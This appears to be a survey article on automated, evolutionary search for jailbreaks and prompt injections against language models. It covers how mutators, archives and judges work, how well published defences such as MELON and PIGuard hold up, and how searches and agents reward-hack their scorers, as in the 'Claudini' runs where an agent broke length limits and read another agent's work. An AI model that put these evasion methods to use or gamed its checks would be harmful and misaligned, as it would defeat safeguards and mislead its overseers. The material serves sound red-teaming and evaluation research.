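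- *Toward Principled LLM Safety Testing* (2025) does match tokens, but it searches through a model's possible responses to a fixed prompt. On a Llama 2 model, guided search found a jailbreak in 7.0% of cases and random sampling in 3.9%.

Some evidence suggests that sampling falls further behind on harder targets. *Learning to Inject* (2026) trains a language model to write prompt injections and compares this with only sampling from the original model. Without the training, the success rate was 10% lower in relative terms on an easier target and 47% lower on a harder one. This matches the calculation above, although the paper's method trains the model's weights and does not evolve prompts.

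*A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) tested an attack that refines its prompts step by step, and 247 of its 477 successes against Anthropic's Fable 5 came at the first step. The paper concludes that deeper refinement brings diminishing returns. Independent sampling would produce the same pattern, because easy cases succeed first, so the result doesn't show whether refinement does better than repeated sampling on the hard cases that remain. Testing that would require trying fresh prompts on those cases with the same compute budget.

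## How is the search turned on an AI model?

To turn the search on an AI model, a tester uses input texts as candidates instead of programs. The scorer now sends each text to the target model, and the target's behaviour becomes the feedback for the next round. The rest of the loop can stay as it is in AlphaEvolve.

| Part of the loop | Search for a program | Search for an adversarial input |
|---|---|---|
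| Candidate | source code | a prompt, or text planted in a document |
| Test | run the program | run the target model on the text |
| Feedback | measurements and error messages | the target's reply and any actions it took |
| Usual end of the search | the budget runs out | the first success, or the budget runs out |

An attacker often needs only one input that works, whereas a mathematician wants the best construction the search can find within its budget. In easy cases, the attacker's search therefore ends after a few queries, each of which is one run of the target model.

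Some searches evolve a separate prompt for each request. Others look for a universal text that works with many requests, which takes more computation because the scorer has to test each candidate on many of them. *EvoFlint* (2026) evolves strategies for multi-turn conversations. A search can also look for excessive caution. *NAAMSE* (2026), a framework for testing AI agents, includes harmless requests and reverses the scoring for them, so that a refusal counts as a failure.

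### From random tokens to prompt optimisers

The early evolutionary attacks on chatbots date from 2023, and one of them did not use a language model as a mutator. *Open Sesame! Universal Black-Box Jailbreaking of Large Language Models* (Lapid, Langberg and Sipper, 2023) started from random strings of tokens and appended them to harmful requests. Crossover joined parts of two strings, and mutation replaced one token with another at random. The score measured how similar in meaning the target's reply was to a reply the attacker wanted, so the search needed only the target's output text.

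Lapid and colleagues searched for one string that would work on all requests, and tested each candidate on 50 of them. This took 50,000 queries with 10 candidates per generation over 100 generations, and 150,000 with 30 candidates. The evolved strings were gibberish. *GAS-Leak-LLM* (2026) also uses a genetic algorithm with black-box access to evolve one suffix for many prompts.

*AutoDAN* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2023) kept the text readable by starting from a jailbreak that a person had written. A language model rephrased it to create the first population and later mutated prompts during the search. The other changes followed fixed rules, which swapped sentences between prompts and replaced words with near-synonyms from higher-scoring prompts. The paper measured readability by perplexity, which is low when a language model can predict the text well. Against a Llama 2 chat model, AutoDAN's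 prompts had an average perplexity of 40 to 54, depending on the version of the algorithm, compared with 1,028 for strings from a gradient method and 23 for the handwritten original. AutoDAN scores a prompt by the probability that the target begins its reply with words of agreement, a probability that many commercial services don't reveal.

GPTFuzzer (Yu, Lin and colleagues, 2023) is based on fuzzing, a way of testing software by feeding a program random inputs until something breaks. Yu and colleagues collected jailbreak templates from the internet, each with a blank for the question. In every round, GPTFuzzer picks a template, rewrites it, fills in a question and queries the target. It adds the new template to the archive if a judge model rates the attack a success, and discards it otherwise. Yu and colleagues report success rates above 90% against ChatGPT and Llama 2, even in runs that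 started only from templates that had failed.

One of GPTFuzzer's rules for choosing the next template gives each one the score

r̄ + c · √(2 ln N / (n + 1))

and picks the highest. Here r̄ is the template's average reward, n is how often the search has chosen it, N is the number of rounds so far, and c sets the weight of exploration. Suppose c is 1 and 100 rounds have passed. A template with an average reward of 0.5 after 40 uses scores 0.97, while one with an average of 0.3 after 4 uses scores 1.66 and goes next. Yu and colleagues warn that even this rule can fixate on the descendants of one early success, and they designed a variant of tree search to spread the choice more widely.

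Two other 2023 methods, PAIR and TAP, do not use a population. In PAIR, a language model writes a prompt, receives the target's reply and a grade, and writes an improved prompt. PAIR runs many of these short threads in parallel and typically needs about twenty queries in total to succeed. TAP lets a thread branch into a tree and cuts off unpromising branches. Alotaibi and Ahmed reproduce results for both methods from HarmBench, a standard benchmark of harmful requests. TAP had a higher success rate than PAIR on seven of eight models, including 85% against 69% on Mixtral. Both stayed below 8% on Llama 2.

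General-purpose prompt optimisers can do the same job. DSPy is a framework for building software from calls to language models, and its optimisers rewrite prompts to raise whatever score the user defines. In *When Prompt Optimization Becomes Jailbreaking*, Shamsi, Chekuru and colleagues (2026) defined that score as the danger of the target's replies, which GPT-5.1 graded from 0 to 1. They ran three of DSPy's optimisers, GEPA, MIPROv2 and SIMBA. GEPA evolves prompts using written reflection. MIPROv2 uses Bayesian optimisation to choose instructions and worked examples together (*STATe-of-Thoughts*, 2026), and is not evolutionary. SIMBA ran for at most four steps.

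| Mean danger score | Claude 4.5 Sonnet | Llama 4 Maverick | Qwen 3 8B | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting prompt | 0.05 | 0.22 | 0.09 | 0.65 |
| MIPROv2 | 0.10 | 0.58 | 0.75 | 0.70 |
| GEPA | 0.24 | 0.47 | 0.48 | 0.73 |
| SIMBA | 0.35 | 0.62 | 0.79 | 0.77 |

Every optimiser raised the score on every model, so tools built to make prompts more helpful needed little more than a new scoring function to become attack tools. The table is weaker evidence of which optimiser is the best attacker. Shamsi and colleagues rank GEPA above MIPROv2, but MIPROv2 did better on two of the four models, and GEPA ran on its lightest setting while MIPROv2 ran on a medium one.

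The candidate in this study was the system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer places before the user's messages. People who use a finished chat product normally can't change it, so the results apply to attackers with a developer's access.

### The search in *The Attacker Moves Second*

Nasr and colleagues built their search attack on OpenEvolve, after two of them had obtained a first result with AlphaEvolve. They used it for prompt injection on 80 test cases from AgentDojo, a benchmark in which an AI assistant uses tools such as e-mail, calendars and chat. Each case combines a task from the user with a task from the attacker. In one case, the user asks who is attending a calendar event, and the attacker wants the assistant to send a harmless e-mail. Each candidate is a piece of text planted in the event's description.

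The attack has three components, which the team kept separate so that each could be replaced.

The controller manages the archive and selects the mutator's input. It keeps candidates on separate islands and sorts them into a MAP-Elites grid by length and diversity, so that long candidates do not compete with short ones. Each round, it draws some of the best candidates and some random ones.

The mutator is Gemini 2.5 Pro with its maximum reasoning budget. The fixed part of its prompt, which another language model drafted and the team edited, describes the attacker's task, the tool calls the assistant should make and the format of the answer. The rest changes every round and contains the selected candidates with their scores and feedback. Separating the two saves money because the system can process the fixed part once and reuse the result.

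The scorer plants a candidate, runs the assistant, and returns what the assistant did along with a separate critic model's rating from 1 to 10.

The search samples eight candidates per round and uses at most 800 queries per case. Against assistants with no added defence, it succeeded in every case when the target was Gemini 2.5 Pro or Llama 3.3 70B, with medians of 13 and 14 queries respectively. When the target was GPT-5 Mini, it succeeded in 75% of cases, and the median success took 58 queries.

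Progress usually stopped after 100 to 200 queries, so Nasr and colleagues suspect that extra queries would help more in parallel than in further sequential rounds. Results also varied widely between runs, and the team expects that several independent runs per case would raise the success rate considerably.

They don't believe the choice of evolutionary algorithm has a large effect. They tried the islands with MAP-Elites and a simpler algorithm with a single pool. The first worked better in a few settings, so they used it from then on without tuning it. They give no figures for this comparison, but their view agrees with Gupta and colleagues' finding that no configuration reliably beat hill climbing on mathematical problems.

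Organising the archive into islands or a grid may make little difference because half of the successes against Gemini come within 13 queries, when the archive holds only about a dozen candidates. A better archive could still help with cases that remain unsolved after hundreds of queries.

### Reinforcement learning and gradient methods

Nasr and colleagues also used reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding its better attempts. Their attacker model makes five attempts per session. After writing each candidate, it receives the target's reply and a score, and it analyzes both before the next attempt. The best of the five scores is the session's result. The team ran 32 independent sessions for each test case, or 160 queries.

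Up to this point, the procedure resembles PAIR. The difference is that a training algorithm called GRPO then adjusts the attacker model's weights. It compares each session with the others in its group:

advantage = (session's score − group's mean) / group's standard deviation

If the group's scores average 4 with a standard deviation of 2, a session that scores 8 has an advantage of +2, and one that scores 2 has an advantage of −1. Training makes the choices in the first session more likely and those in the second less likely.

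An evolutionary search keeps its progress in the archive and leaves the mutator's weights unchanged, so the mutator benefits only from the few candidates that fit into its prompt. Reinforcement learning updates the mutator's weights, so what it learns can influence every later proposal. However, it requires a mutator whose weights the tester can train, while an evolutionary search can use any model that answers prompts, including the strongest commercial ones.

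Progress can also be sudden when the attacker model learns by updating its weights. Against one defence, the model did poorly at first, found a few partly successful candidates midway through training, and then improved them quickly. Its score rose more gradually against other defences.

Gradient methods learn nothing that outlasts the string they are working on.

| | Gradient method | Evolutionary search | Reinforcement learning |
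|---|---|---|---|
| What changes between rounds | tokens in one string | the archive | the attacker model's weights |
| Who writes new candidates | a formula | a language model with fixed weights | a language model in training |
| Access to the target in this study | weights | text and actions | text, plus output probabilities for most scores |

The standard gradient method uses 256,000 queries to produce one string, compared with at most 800 for the search. The difference in computing power is smaller, because each query in the search has the assistant carry out a whole task, while a gradient method's query only computes how likely a given reply is.

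The study doesn't show which method is strongest. For each defence, Nasr and colleagues chose the attack they thought most likely to work, and they report no defence on which they ran both the evolutionary search and reinforcement learning. They used both reinforcement learning and the gradient method on only one defence, with similar success rates of 98% and 96%.

### What does the language model add?

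In the most direct measurement, Liu and colleagues added AutoDAN's components one at a time and counted an attack as successful if the reply contained no typical refusal phrase. They evolved the prompts against Llama 2, then reused them on GPT-3.5.

| Version of AutoDAN | Llama 2 | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Basic genetic algorithm | 27% | 30% |
| + handwritten jailbreak as the start | 42% | 45% |
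| + language model as mutator, instead of synonym replacement | 56% | 62% |
| + separate search over words | 61% | 66% |

Replacing synonym edits with edits by a language model raised success by about 15 percentage points on both models. The gain was similar under a stricter check, in which a language model judged whether the reply really answered the request. Using a handwritten starting point raised success by about as much as using a language model for the edits.

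In the later paper *An Evolutionary Black-Box Framework for Adversarial Prompt Generation in Large Language Models*, Sun and Karafili mutate prompts with fixed edits that replace, delete or insert single words. A language model rephrased their starting templates but took no part in the search itself. One version of the algorithm combines mutation with crossover, and the other uses mutation alone. Both stop after at most eight generations.

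| Target, with its standard system prompt | Unaltered text | With crossover | Mutation only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 7B | 20% | 100% | 100% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 13% | 99% | 99.5% |
| Llama 2 7B | 1% | 24% | 30% |

Word-level edits were enough for the two weaker targets. The starting templates may explain much of this, because many of these attacks succeeded within the first few generations. The same method failed most of the time on Llama 2. In a longer run of 64 generations on one difficult case, the score stayed flat for long stretches.

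These success rates are probably too high, because Sun and Karafili also count any reply without a refusal phrase as a success. By that measure, 65% of the unaltered texts succeeded against Llama 2 when it ran without its system prompt.

Sun and Karafili also compared their method with AutoDAN after switching off AutoDAN's language-model mutations. On Llama 2, AutoDAN reached 38% in its simpler version and 61% in its full one. This could mean that a more informative score, based on the target's output probabilities, can make up for a simple mutator. But the comparison is shaky because Sun and Karafili say they used a different set of requests for it, yet they list the same results for their own method as on the first set.

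A search without a language model also depends heavily on the material its designers provide. *Compositional Evolutionary Probing of LLM Safety Alignment* builds candidates from phrases, groups of tokens, and separators, and turns groups that repeatedly score well into reusable building blocks. Against a Llama 3 model, the search produced 40 of these blocks from a hand-picked pool of 5,000 tokens and none from a random pool of the same size.

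*Quality-Diversity Evolution for Discovering Diverse Vulnerabilities in LLM Safety* (2026) avoids gibberish by restricting the search to combinations of fixed options: six strategies, an optional second strategy, six text encodings, and a persona. This gives only 252 combinations per persona (6 × 7 × 6), not counting smaller structural parts. The search can find which options work together, but it can't add new ones. A language model removes the need for a fixed set of options because it can propose any text it can write.

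A language model can also use feedback that a fixed edit ignores. In *EvoFlint*, the mutator reads the whole conversation with the target, works out where the attack went wrong and revises the strategy. According to the paper, the full transcript is essential because a summary would lose the wording needed for this diagnosis. *Evolving Jailbreaks* (2026) likewise gives the results of earlier candidates to a language model that handles the starting population, mutation and crossover, so it can reason about which parts to keep. However, the language model sometimes writes candidates whose parts don't fit together, so the system needs an extra step to check and repair them.

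The one ablation that isolated detailed diagnosis gives weaker support for it. Alotaibi and Ahmed's REPRO sorts the target's refusals into types and uses the type to guide the next mutation. They removed this component and three others one at a time, testing on 50 harmful requests with up to 100 rounds each.

| Version of REPRO | GPT-4o mini | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 100% | 98% |
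| Without analysis of refusals | 100% | 94% |
| Without crossover by a language model | 90% | 90% |
| Strategies chosen at random | 88% | 90% |
| Without keeping the best candidates | 90% | 94% |

The analysis of refusals made no measurable difference. Letting the language model combine several parents and learning which strategies to favour both seem to have helped. But each version ran only once, and no single difference was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. REPRO also replaces the target's words with a category, so its result doesn't contradict the preference for full transcripts in *EvoFlint*.

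REPRO's mutator was a compressed open model with 7 billion parameters. A 24-billion-parameter model did no better, but both reached 100%, so the comparison could not show whether the larger model was better. The requests were also too easy to reveal much about mutation. In a sample of 211 requests and targets, the median search took 24 queries, the usual size of the starting population, so more than half ended before evolution began. In most runs, that population included prompts that had worked on earlier requests. On a harder set of requests, the median was 66 queries, equal to the starting population plus two rounds of 21 new candidates. The longest search took 5,589 queries.

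The same language model can help the search in different ways, depending on its instructions. *ContextualJailbreak* (2026) uses five mutators, each of which rewrites candidates differently. Some mainly led the search to new kinds of candidates, while another was mainly useful for turning promising candidates into successful ones. The five worked better together than any one did alone.

A language model's tendencies may narrow the search. *Mutation Without Variation* (2026), which studies programs, raises the possibility that repeated rewriting pulls candidates towards forms common in the model's training data, even when the instructions don't specify them. Something similar may happen with attacks. The search by Nasr and colleagues tried many formats, languages and disguises without human guidance, but the team noticed no completely new strategy when they quickly inspected the results.

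## How is an attack scored, and what happens when the score is wrong?

A scorer for attacks could return 1 when the attacker reaches the goal and 0 otherwise. As with programs, selection could not then favour a near miss, and against a robust target nearly every early candidate would score 0. Nasr and colleagues point out that this essentially turns the search into random search.

### Signals that a search can climb

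The scorers in use differ in what they cost and how they err.

| Signal | Main cost | Typical error |
|---|---|---|
| Absence of refusal phrases | almost none | any reply without a stock refusal counts as a success |
| Rating from a judge model | an extra model call per candidate | replies that merely sound harmful or stay on topic get high ratings |
| Written feedback | longer prompts for the mutator | the mutator may misread why a candidate failed |
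| Output probabilities | access that many services don't offer | a likely opening doesn't guarantee that the rest follows |
| Check of tool calls | a full run of the task | near misses look like total failures |

Nasr and colleagues combine three of these signals. They guide their evolutionary search with written feedback and a critic model's rating, and use the assistant's tool calls to decide whether an attack succeeded. They did not find output probabilities useful here. One likely reason is that hijacking an assistant takes several actions, and the probability of one fixed phrase is a poor predictor of whether the assistant will carry them all out.

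Scoring an attack that aims to trigger a tool call takes little interpretation, because a program only has to check whether, for example, an e-mail was sent. But in a competition Nasr and colleagues ran, where people attacked tool-using assistants, the automatic check was sometimes wrong and human judges had to rule on appeals.

Jailbreaks usually lack such a check, because success depends on the content of a reply. *Did the LLM Answer the Question?* (Davis, Emil-Popescu and Jana, 2026) gives two examples of misjudged replies. In one, a user asked for an advertisement persuading children to eat laundry detergent, and the model warned parents about the danger instead. A phrase check counted the warning as a successful jailbreak because it contained no stock refusal. In the other, a user asked how to mine cryptocurrency on hijacked devices. The model instead gave advice on investigating a compromised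 wallet, which a judge model counted as a success.

### How well judge models agree with people

*TRAP* (Mirbagheri and Sadeghzadeh, 2026) compared nine automatic judges with people. Three people labelled each response without seeing the judges' verdicts, and the majority vote set the human label. The table gives the results for six of the judges. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of successful jailbreaks that a judge catches and the share of failed attempts that it rejects, so guessing gives 0.5.

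| Judge | Responses it called jailbreaks | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| People, by majority | 46% | |
| GPT-5.2 | 43% | 0.92 |
| Classifier released with HarmBench | 42% | 0.92 |
| GPT-4 with PAIR's instructions | 34% | 0.82 |
| GPT-4 with TAP's instructions | 29% | 0.80 |
| Llama Guard 4, a general safety classifier | 73% | 0.73 |
| AutoDAN's list of refusal phrases | 79% | 0.64 |

PAIR and TAP give GPT-4 the same instructions and inputs, so the gap between their two rows comes from randomness in GPT-4's answers. Another of the nine judges, Claude Opus 5, has no accuracy figure because it refused to grade many of the responses. The choice of judge also changed which of five attack methods ranked first.

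Other recent checks report anything from excellent to modest agreement, partly because they sampled different kinds of responses:

- In *Attention-Guided Reward for Reinforcement Learning-based Jailbreak against Large Reasoning Models* (2026), GPT-4 matched the human majority on 96 of 100 responses. The people agreed with each other almost perfectly, so these were clear cases.
- In *Few-Shot Truly Benign DPO Attack for Jailbreaking LLMs* (2026), GPT-5 mini agreed with two people on 82% and 81% of 288 responses. The two people agreed with each other on only 76%.
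- *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (2025) concentrated on hard cases. Its researchers agreed with Gemini 2.5 Flash on 91% of 80 verdicts about harmful answers, and on 79% of 104 verdicts about whether a model had refused a harmless request.
- *MultiBreak* (2026) found opposite errors in two judges. GPT-4.1 mini rarely flagged harmless answers but missed harmful ones, while Llama Guard flagged many harmless ones.

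A search mainly needs its scorer to rank candidates correctly. *PAST2HARM* (2026) found a rank correlation of 0.87 between GPT-4o's severity ratings and human ratings.

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) reports much worse results, based on 6,642 human labels for responses from four open models under five attack methods. Four judges did only slightly better than chance on average on a set with equal numbers of harmful and harmless responses. The HarmBench classifier, which did so well in Mirbagheri and Sadeghzadeh's comparison, fell to 45% accuracy on one combination of model and attack.

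The choice of responses probably explains much of this difference. People labelled only responses that an earlier judge had flagged as harmful. This removed most plain refusals, which are easy to judge, and left real successes mixed with convincing false ones. The figures therefore understate how well judges do on responses in general. They are a better guide to how well judges separate real successes from false ones among candidates that have already scored well, a harder task that every evolutionary search creates.

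The choice of judge can affect the reported success rate more than the choice of attack. Davis and colleagues ran a gradient-based attack on a small Qwen model and used three judge models, with 8 to 12 billion parameters, to decide whether each response complied with the request. The reported success rate was 6% with one judge and 88% with another. The team ran the attack separately for each judge, so some of the 82-point gap may come from differences between the runs.

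### Why selection magnifies scoring errors

Suppose a search tests 10,000 candidates, of which 1% truly succeed. The judge correctly labels all the real successes but wrongly passes 5% of the failures. Its balanced accuracy is 0.975, higher than that of any judge in the comparison above.

| | Judge passes | Judge rejects |
|---|---|---|
| 100 real successes | 100 | 0 |
| 9,900 failures | 495 | 9,405 |

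Only 100 of the 595 reported successes are real, or about 17%. This share is the judge's precision. If a share p of candidates truly succeeds, and the judge passes a share s of the successes and a share f of the failures, then

precision = p·s / (p·s + (1 − p)·f)

With the same judge, precision falls quickly as real successes become rarer:

| Candidates that truly succeed | Reported successes that are real |
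|---|---|
| 30% | 90% |
| 10% | 69% |
| 1% | 17% |
| 0.1% | 2% |

A judge that works well on a weak target can therefore be almost useless on a robust one. False positives matter less where attacks succeed often. In *Reasoning as an Attack Surface* (2026), five people judged the responses that an evolutionary search obtained for a set of harmful requests. By majority verdict, the search succeeded on 88% of requests against OpenAI's o1-mini and 84% against o3-mini. Success rates based on the human verdicts were generally only slightly below the automated judge's.

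Judge errors matter more when a search makes many attempts. If a target never complies but the judge wrongly marks a random 5% of its replies as successes, the chance of at least one reported success is 64% after 20 candidates and 99.4% after 100. A search that tries up to 100 candidates and stops at the first reported success would therefore report a success rate of about 99% against this target. *A Coin Flip for Safety* found this effect in an attack that tries up to 10,000 random variations of a request. In one comparison, this attack had the highest reported success rate of those tested, but the lowest after correction for the judge's precision.

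Besides random scoring errors, an evolutionary search can have errors that are inherited. A candidate that fools the scorer becomes a parent and passes on whatever fooled it. *Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents* (2026) warns that a single such candidate can dominate the choice of parents and make the rest of the search meaningless. Oved and colleagues observed this when they compared evolution with independent sampling. In the worst run on ordering database transactions, the 69 highest-scoring programs all used the same exploit, and more than a third of all candidates reached its score.

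### Searches that exploited their scorers

Reward hacking means raising the score without achieving what the score should measure. It can happen whenever the scorer has a flaw and the search tries enough candidates to hit on one that exploits it, even if nothing in the search intends to cheat.

In Oved and colleagues' transaction task, one program exploited the scorer by placing only 3 of the 300 transactions. The scorer measured throughput and accepted the incomplete schedule, so the program scored about five times as high as the best independent samples. Only 3 of 120 runs ended with a winner that left out transactions, but anyone who kept the best result of many runs would have chosen one of these. Once the team required complete schedules, the lead over independent samples fell to 2%.

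The same study found gaps in two other scorers. Some winning programs for planning data transfers misreported the prices of network connections, and the simulator used the false prices to calculate their costs. Some winning programs for scheduling requests to a language model answered as few as 2% of the requests. Circle packing and the Heilbronn problem had no such winners, because their scorers check that the output is valid.

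A search in *Discovering KV Cache Eviction Policies via LLM-Guided Program Evolution* (2026) also went wrong because of a missing check. The evolved programs had to choose which parts of a language model's working memory to keep within a fixed limit, but the scorer did not check how many parts a program kept. One run found a program that did nothing. Another found a promising program at iteration 1,073 but replaced it with an exploit at iteration 1,264, so the study reports the earlier program as its result.

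A proxy score can fail in a similar way in attacks on AI models. Nasr and colleagues used reinforcement learning to make a defended model print a fixed term, and scored candidates by how likely the model was to produce it. The attacker model could write the term as well as the text around it. It learned to repeat a string many times, which raised the score because language models in general are more likely to echo repeated text. The higher score therefore gave no meaningful evidence about the defence.

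The search can also find prompts that fool the judge model. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) reports this from the development of Rainbow Teaming, whose first version used a model to score how unsafe each response was. The search produced prompts so unusual that the scorer rated safe responses as unsafe, and selection then favoured those prompts.

Even checks of tool calls can have this weakness if they contain a judge model. *Gaia2* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents, used its automatic checker as the reward in a training experiment. The agents learned to put increasingly complex code into their tool calls, which overwhelmed the checker's judge model and made it accept wrong actions.

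In *Claudini* (2026), the candidates were attack algorithms written by AI agents. Each algorithm had to find a short string that makes a model produce a given target text. Its score was a loss, which is low when the model is likely to produce that text. In one series of 100 versions, the agent stopped finding real improvements around version 95. It then lengthened the string beyond the permitted limit, searched for random seeds that gave a low loss, and started each run from the best string of the previous run. These changes sharply reduced the loss on the training example but did not help on new examples.

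In another experiment, GPT-5.5 found an unintended shortcut in only eight attempts. The targets were random sequences shorter than the string, so the algorithm could put the target into its starting string. This broke no rule, but it did not improve the search method. In a third run, an agent noticed that another agent was using the same processors, read the other agent's solutions and tried to build on them. The researchers stopped the run and restarted it from an earlier point.

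### Remedies and their limits

Scoring real actions works best when the attacker's goal is an action. The critic's rating can still guide the search, as in the work by Nasr and colleagues, while success is measured by tool calls. An error in the rating then wastes queries but does not inflate the reported success rate. This arrangement doesn't help when the goal is harmful text. Even for actions, the check has to be complete, or it can miss failures like that of the transaction scheduler, which scheduled only some of the transactions.

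Re-running winners can catch such gaps if the second run includes a stricter check. Oved and colleagues re-ran a program only when it would have taken the lead, which meant about six re-runs per search instead of 200. However, re-running the data transfer programs reproduced the false prices exactly. The team found that exploit only by comparing the network each program had submitted with the one it had received. Seven of the 120 winners on that task could not run again.

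Re-running an adversarial prompt means sending the same text to the target again. This shows how often the prompt works and reveals any success that depended on one lucky reply, but it does not reveal the error if the judge misreads the reply every time.

Held-out tests score the winner on cases not used in the search, but they can miss an exploit if they have the same flaw as the original test. In *Claudini*, they exposed the longer strings and lucky seeds but not GPT-5.5's shortcut. The shortcut's loss was even lower on held-out targets (0.04) than on training targets (0.09), because it works for any random target of that length. Its weakness only showed when the researchers used the algorithm for prompt injection against a different model, and it did worse than an older method with tuned settings.

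A second judge helps more the less its errors overlap with the first judge's. In the example with 10,000 candidates, suppose the second judge also passes every real success and 5% of failures. If its errors are independent of the first judge's, about 25 of the 495 false successes remain, and precision rises from 17% to 80%. If it repeats half of the first judge's errors, about 248 remain, and precision rises only to 29%.

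*A Coin Flip for Safety* found that judges share errors. One judge was right on only 17% of the responses that all the other judges in its panel got wrong. For some types of request, the judges agreed almost unanimously but were consistently wrong.

A second judge can also look at different evidence. In *Effective Harness Engineering*, a separate agent reads the code of each candidate that passes the tests. If it suspects an exploit, the system bars the candidate from becoming a parent. This stops the exploit from spreading to later candidates as well as from winning the search. However, it adds an agent session for every candidate that passes, and the inspecting agent can make mistakes.

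Changing the judge's task can make it harder to fool. *Rainbow Teaming* replaced its numerical scorer with a judge that compares responses with one another, and this judge resisted the exploit better. *Gaia2* added a style check to its judge, which stopped the use of overcomplicated code.

Davis and colleagues score a response by working backward from it. A model sees only the response and reconstructs the request that the response would answer. The system also writes five decoy requests, which resemble the original but ask for something different. A model compares the reconstruction with each decoy and decides which of the two, if either, asks for the same thing as the original. The response counts as a jailbreak if the reconstruction wins most of the five comparisons.

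This reduced the gap between judge models on the gradient-based attack from 82 points to 12, and almost no refusals counted as successes. But the method missed many jailbreaks. On responses that fully answered a harmful request, its scores were off by an average of 0.43 on a scale from 0 to 1, often because the response did not reveal enough to reconstruct the request. Davis and colleagues also warn that a search might learn to exploit the method if the search used it as its scorer.

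Teams can also test a judge before they rely on it. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (2026) predicts which of a judge's weaknesses a model will exploit when trained against that judge. The predictions help teams choose a judge, but the study covers only exploits that researchers had already described.

Another option is to accept that the judge makes mistakes and correct the results for them. *A Coin Flip for Safety* recommends multiplying the reported success rate by the judge's precision, and collecting several reported successes per request instead of stopping at the first. If precision is 17% and errors are independent, there is about an 84% chance that at least one of ten reported successes is real. In an evolutionary search, however, all ten may descend from one exploit, in which case the other nine add almost no evidence. Successes from separate runs are better evidence. The precision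 also has to be measured with human labels for the same attack and target, since it varies with both.

All these remedies require people to read samples at some point. Nasr and colleagues checked all their attacks by hand to make sure none exploited the scoring. *EvilGenie* (2025), a benchmark for reward hacking in programming, combines human review with held-out tests, judge models and a check for edits to the test files.

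Reading only the reported successes reveals false positives but not missed jailbreaks, so the sample should include some rejected candidates. Labellers also need a clear definition of success. Those for *A Coin Flip for Safety* counted a response as harmful if the model tried to comply, even if its instructions would not work. Requiring usable instructions would have lowered the success rates further.

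## How well do AI defences withstand the search?

Developers often test a defence only with existing attacks, and many defences look nearly perfect in these tests. Nasr and colleagues instead adapted their attacks to each of 12 published defences. The original papers had reported attack success rates near zero for most of the 12, but the adapted attacks got past most of them more than 90% of the time. Only part of this result comes from evolutionary search, which the team used on eight of the defences. They used reinforcement learning on the other four.

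### Twelve defences in four families

| Family | Approach | Attacked with the search | Attacked with reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | extra wording tells the model what to trust or refuse | Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching | RPO |
| Training | developers train the model on examples of attacks | MetaSecAlign | Circuit Breakers, StruQ |
| Filtering | a separate classifier blocks suspicious text | Protect AI, PromptGuard, PIGuard, Model Armor | none |
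| Secret knowledge | a hidden check shows whether outside text has changed the model's behaviour | MELON | Data Sentinel |

Prompt Sandwiching, for example, repeats the user's request after the untrusted text to keep the model on that task. MELON runs the assistant a second time with a harmless request in place of the user's. If both runs make the same tool calls, the calls probably come from planted text, and MELON raises an alarm.

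Reinforcement learning succeeded in every test case against Circuit Breakers and StruQ, and in 98% of cases against RPO. It also got past Data Sentinel every time, and the hijacked model then did the attacker's task about as accurately as an undefended model. The 12 defences were tested on different benchmarks, so these rates can't be used to rank them.

People also attacked the eight defences that the search was run against. In a public competition, they found 265 working injections against Spotlighting, 178 against Prompt Sandwiching and 69 against MELON.

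### Results on AgentDojo

All the search results come from the same 80 AgentDojo cases, so they are easier to compare. The static attack is a fixed template that comes with the benchmark. The target is Gemini 2.5 Pro except in the last two columns. The medians include only cases in which the search succeeded.

| Defence | Ordinary tasks completed | Static attack | Search | Median queries | Search on GPT-5 Mini | Median queries on GPT-5 Mini |
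|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74% | 30% | 100% | 13 | 75% | 58 |
| Spotlighting | 75% | 28% | 99% | 14 | 47% | 73.5 |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 73% | 21% | 95% | 14 | 69% | 38 |
| PromptGuard | 72% | 26% | 94% | 21 | 75% | 45 |
| Model Armor | 59% | 28% | 90% | 22 | 56% | 76 |
| Protect AI | 39% | 15% | 90% | 30 | 81% | 81 |
| MELON | 58% | 0% | 89% | 20 | 71% | 110 |
| PIGuard | 39% | 0% | 71% | 46 | 49% | 82 |

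On GPT-5 Mini, the static attack failed in every case, with or without a defence. The search succeeded against the undefended model in 75% of cases, so a static test alone would have made the model look perfectly secure when it was not. Switching from Gemini to GPT-5 Mini lowered the search's success rate by 25 percentage points, more than any defence except PIGuard did on Gemini.

Nasr and colleagues conclude that prompting defences add no robustness. That fits the results on Gemini but not those on GPT-5 Mini, where Spotlighting cut the search's success from 75% to 47%. With 80 cases, chance alone is unlikely to explain a gap that large. The team expects that a bigger budget would also break GPT-5 Mini most of the time, but did not test this. (Protect AI's 81% on that model is not evidence that the filter helps attackers. The team left out attack goals that the filter makes impossible,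 so the rate comes from a smaller set of cases.)

PIGuard resisted the search best, with attack success rates between 49% and 71% on the four models tested. But it also blocks harmless text that the assistant needs, so Gemini completed only 39% of AgentDojo's ordinary tasks with PIGuard in place, down from 74%. Nasr and colleagues doubt that PIGuard would keep its advantage if its operators tuned it to raise fewer false alarms. PromptGuard reduced usefulness by only two points, but it barely slowed the search.

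MetaSecAlign has no row in the table because it is itself a model, a version of Llama 3.3 70B trained to ignore planted instructions. Training reduced the static attack's success from 35% to 5%, but the search still succeeded in 96% of cases, compared with 100% on the original Llama. The median number of queries rose from 14 to 37. MetaSecAlign also completed more ordinary tasks than the original, 73% compared with 57%.

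When the target had a filter, the search received the filter's verdict and confidence score as feedback, which a real attacker might not get. Knowledge of the defence helped but was not essential. Against MELON on Llama, the search succeeded in 76% of cases without any information about the defence, and in 95% when the mutator had a full description of it.

### People against the search

The competition drew more than 500 people and offered $20,000 in prizes. Twenty-nine of its scenarios matched ones the search had attempted, with the same attack, model and defence.

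| Attacker | Scenarios broken |
|---|---|
| All participants together | 100% |
| Best individual who tried all 29 | 75% |
| Search, with up to 800 queries per scenario | 69% |

The best individual beat the search by about two scenarios. Only three people tried all 29, and the search beat the other two.

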